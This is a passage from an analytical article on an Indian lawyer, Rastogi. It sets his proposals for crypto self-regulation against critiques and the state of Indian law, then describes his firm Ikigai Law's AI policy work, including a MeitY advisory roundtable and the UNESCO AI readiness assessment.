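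Rastogi's request for broad principles is odd given that he prefers numerous, clear rules. A company can't tell from a general duty of fairness whether it may run a particular advertisement. The self-regulatory organisation would resolve this by supplying the detail, but the industry would then be writing many of its own rules.

Damodaran, Vanguri and Sharma (2024) argue in *Crypto Assets*, a policy brief for the Indian think tank ICRIER, that relying on an industry body is inadequate for protecting investors in the long run, because such a body has a conflict of interest and no legal power to enforce its decisions. Crypto companies had already misled customers with advertisements that exaggerated returns, and some exchanges had inflated their trading volumes with fake trades. The brief does not mention Rastogi.

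Their main Indian example is the 2010 microfinance crisis in Andhra Pradesh, where lenders charged high interest and used coercion to collect debts even though two industry associations already existed. The state government stepped in, citing more than 80 suicides allegedly linked to defaults on small loans. The example supports the objection only in part. One of the associations was barely a year old, and neither resembled the government-created body that Rastogi had in mind. The state's emergency law also brought lending almost to a halt, the kind of damage he feared from heavy regulation. Still, he is not reported to have said whether his organisation could fine or expel a member, and without a power of that kind it would share the associations' weakness.

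Outlook India's *Self-Regulation* describes how Japan's financial regulator has formally recognised an association of crypto exchanges that sets standards, audits its members and disciplines them. This model addresses the lack of enforcement but not the conflict of interest. It also depends on a regulator willing to give the industry a formal role, and the RBI has shown no sign of wanting to.

Damodaran and colleagues would also begin with self-regulation, so they disagree with Rastogi less than it first appears. They see it as a temporary measure until the government fills the regulatory gap, followed by sandboxes and then internationally consistent rules. Like Rastogi, they believe in certainty. They cite Hong Kong, where strict licensing has not made the market unpopular, and conclude that a market "only has to be certain". They and Rastogi mainly disagree about whether the industry or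 the state should have the final say once the rules are in place, and their case for the state is stronger on investor protection.

India has not adopted Rastogi's plan or theirs. Damodaran and colleagues noted that, as of July 2024, the government had not introduced the 2021 bill in Parliament. It has instead extended existing laws. Tax law has defined "virtual digital assets" since the 2022–23 budget, and exchanges, custodians and wallet providers have had to follow anti-money-laundering rules since March 2023. Ahluwalia, Malhotra and Anand (2025), in *Fintech 2025*, add that the securities regulator's framework does not cover blockchain assets. Companies must therefore pay tax and check their customers' identities, but no dedicated law sets out what else they may do. Rastogi complained about similar uncertainty before the Supreme Court case.

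### Artificial intelligence

Rastogi does not appear to have set out a developed position on AI regulation under his own name. His firm has done a fair amount of work on the subject, but that work does not necessarily reflect his own opinions.

Some of the work is ordinary legal advice. Chambers reports that the firm advised Peak XV Partners, a venture capital firm, on how AI regulation across South East Asia would affect its investments. Ikigai Law has also brought companies together to discuss what the government should do. In March 2024 it gathered 20 founders, investors, lawyers and policy advisers in Bengaluru, soon after MeitY issued an advisory telling companies to seek government permission before releasing under-tested or unreliable AI models to the public. According to Ikigai Law's *A Roundtable On AI* (2024), everyone there considered the advisory a knee-jerk response. Ministers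 had tried to reassure startups that it applied only to significant platforms, but this left the largest startups unsure whether they were included. MeitY revised the advisory about a week later and exempted startups.

Investors at the discussion said that a basic level of certainty made them more willing to invest. This is similar to Rastogi's view, but the write-up does not attribute any remark to him. Participants disagreed about whether AI should have a self-regulatory organisation. Some thought it would build trust by giving the government safety parameters, while others doubted it would achieve much and expected its members' interests to conflict. Rastogi has supported such a body for cryptocurrency, but we cannot infer from this which side he would take on AI.

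India's official position has since begun to change. The government issued voluntary AI governance guidelines in November 2025, and in July 2026 it announced that it would start drafting AI regulation.

The firm's most prominent AI project is its work on UNESCO's assessment of India's readiness for AI. Ikigai Law was the implementing partner, according to Press Information Bureau's *UNESCO and MeitY Host the 5th Stakeholder Consultation on AI Readiness Assessment* (2025). The assessment uses a standard UNESCO method, with questions about a country's laws, society, economy, science and infrastructure. The government release covers the last of five consultations, held in New Delhi with more than 200 experts, and does not list Rastogi among the speakers. UNESCO and MeitY launched the finished report at India's AI summit in February 2026. Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights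 India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI* gives the number of people consulted as more than 600, while Menon, writing in the firm's newsletter, gives it as more than 650.

Menon described that January as "less about reacting to policy and more about shaping it", which fairly describes a project meant to give the government recommendations. Ikigai Law's role also raises a question of independence. According to the government release, UNESCO expects an independent consultant or research organisation to carry out these assessments, but the firm's client list includes both MeitY and Microsoft. A firm that advises AI companies had an official part in assessing how India should govern AI, though this does not show that any client influenced the report.
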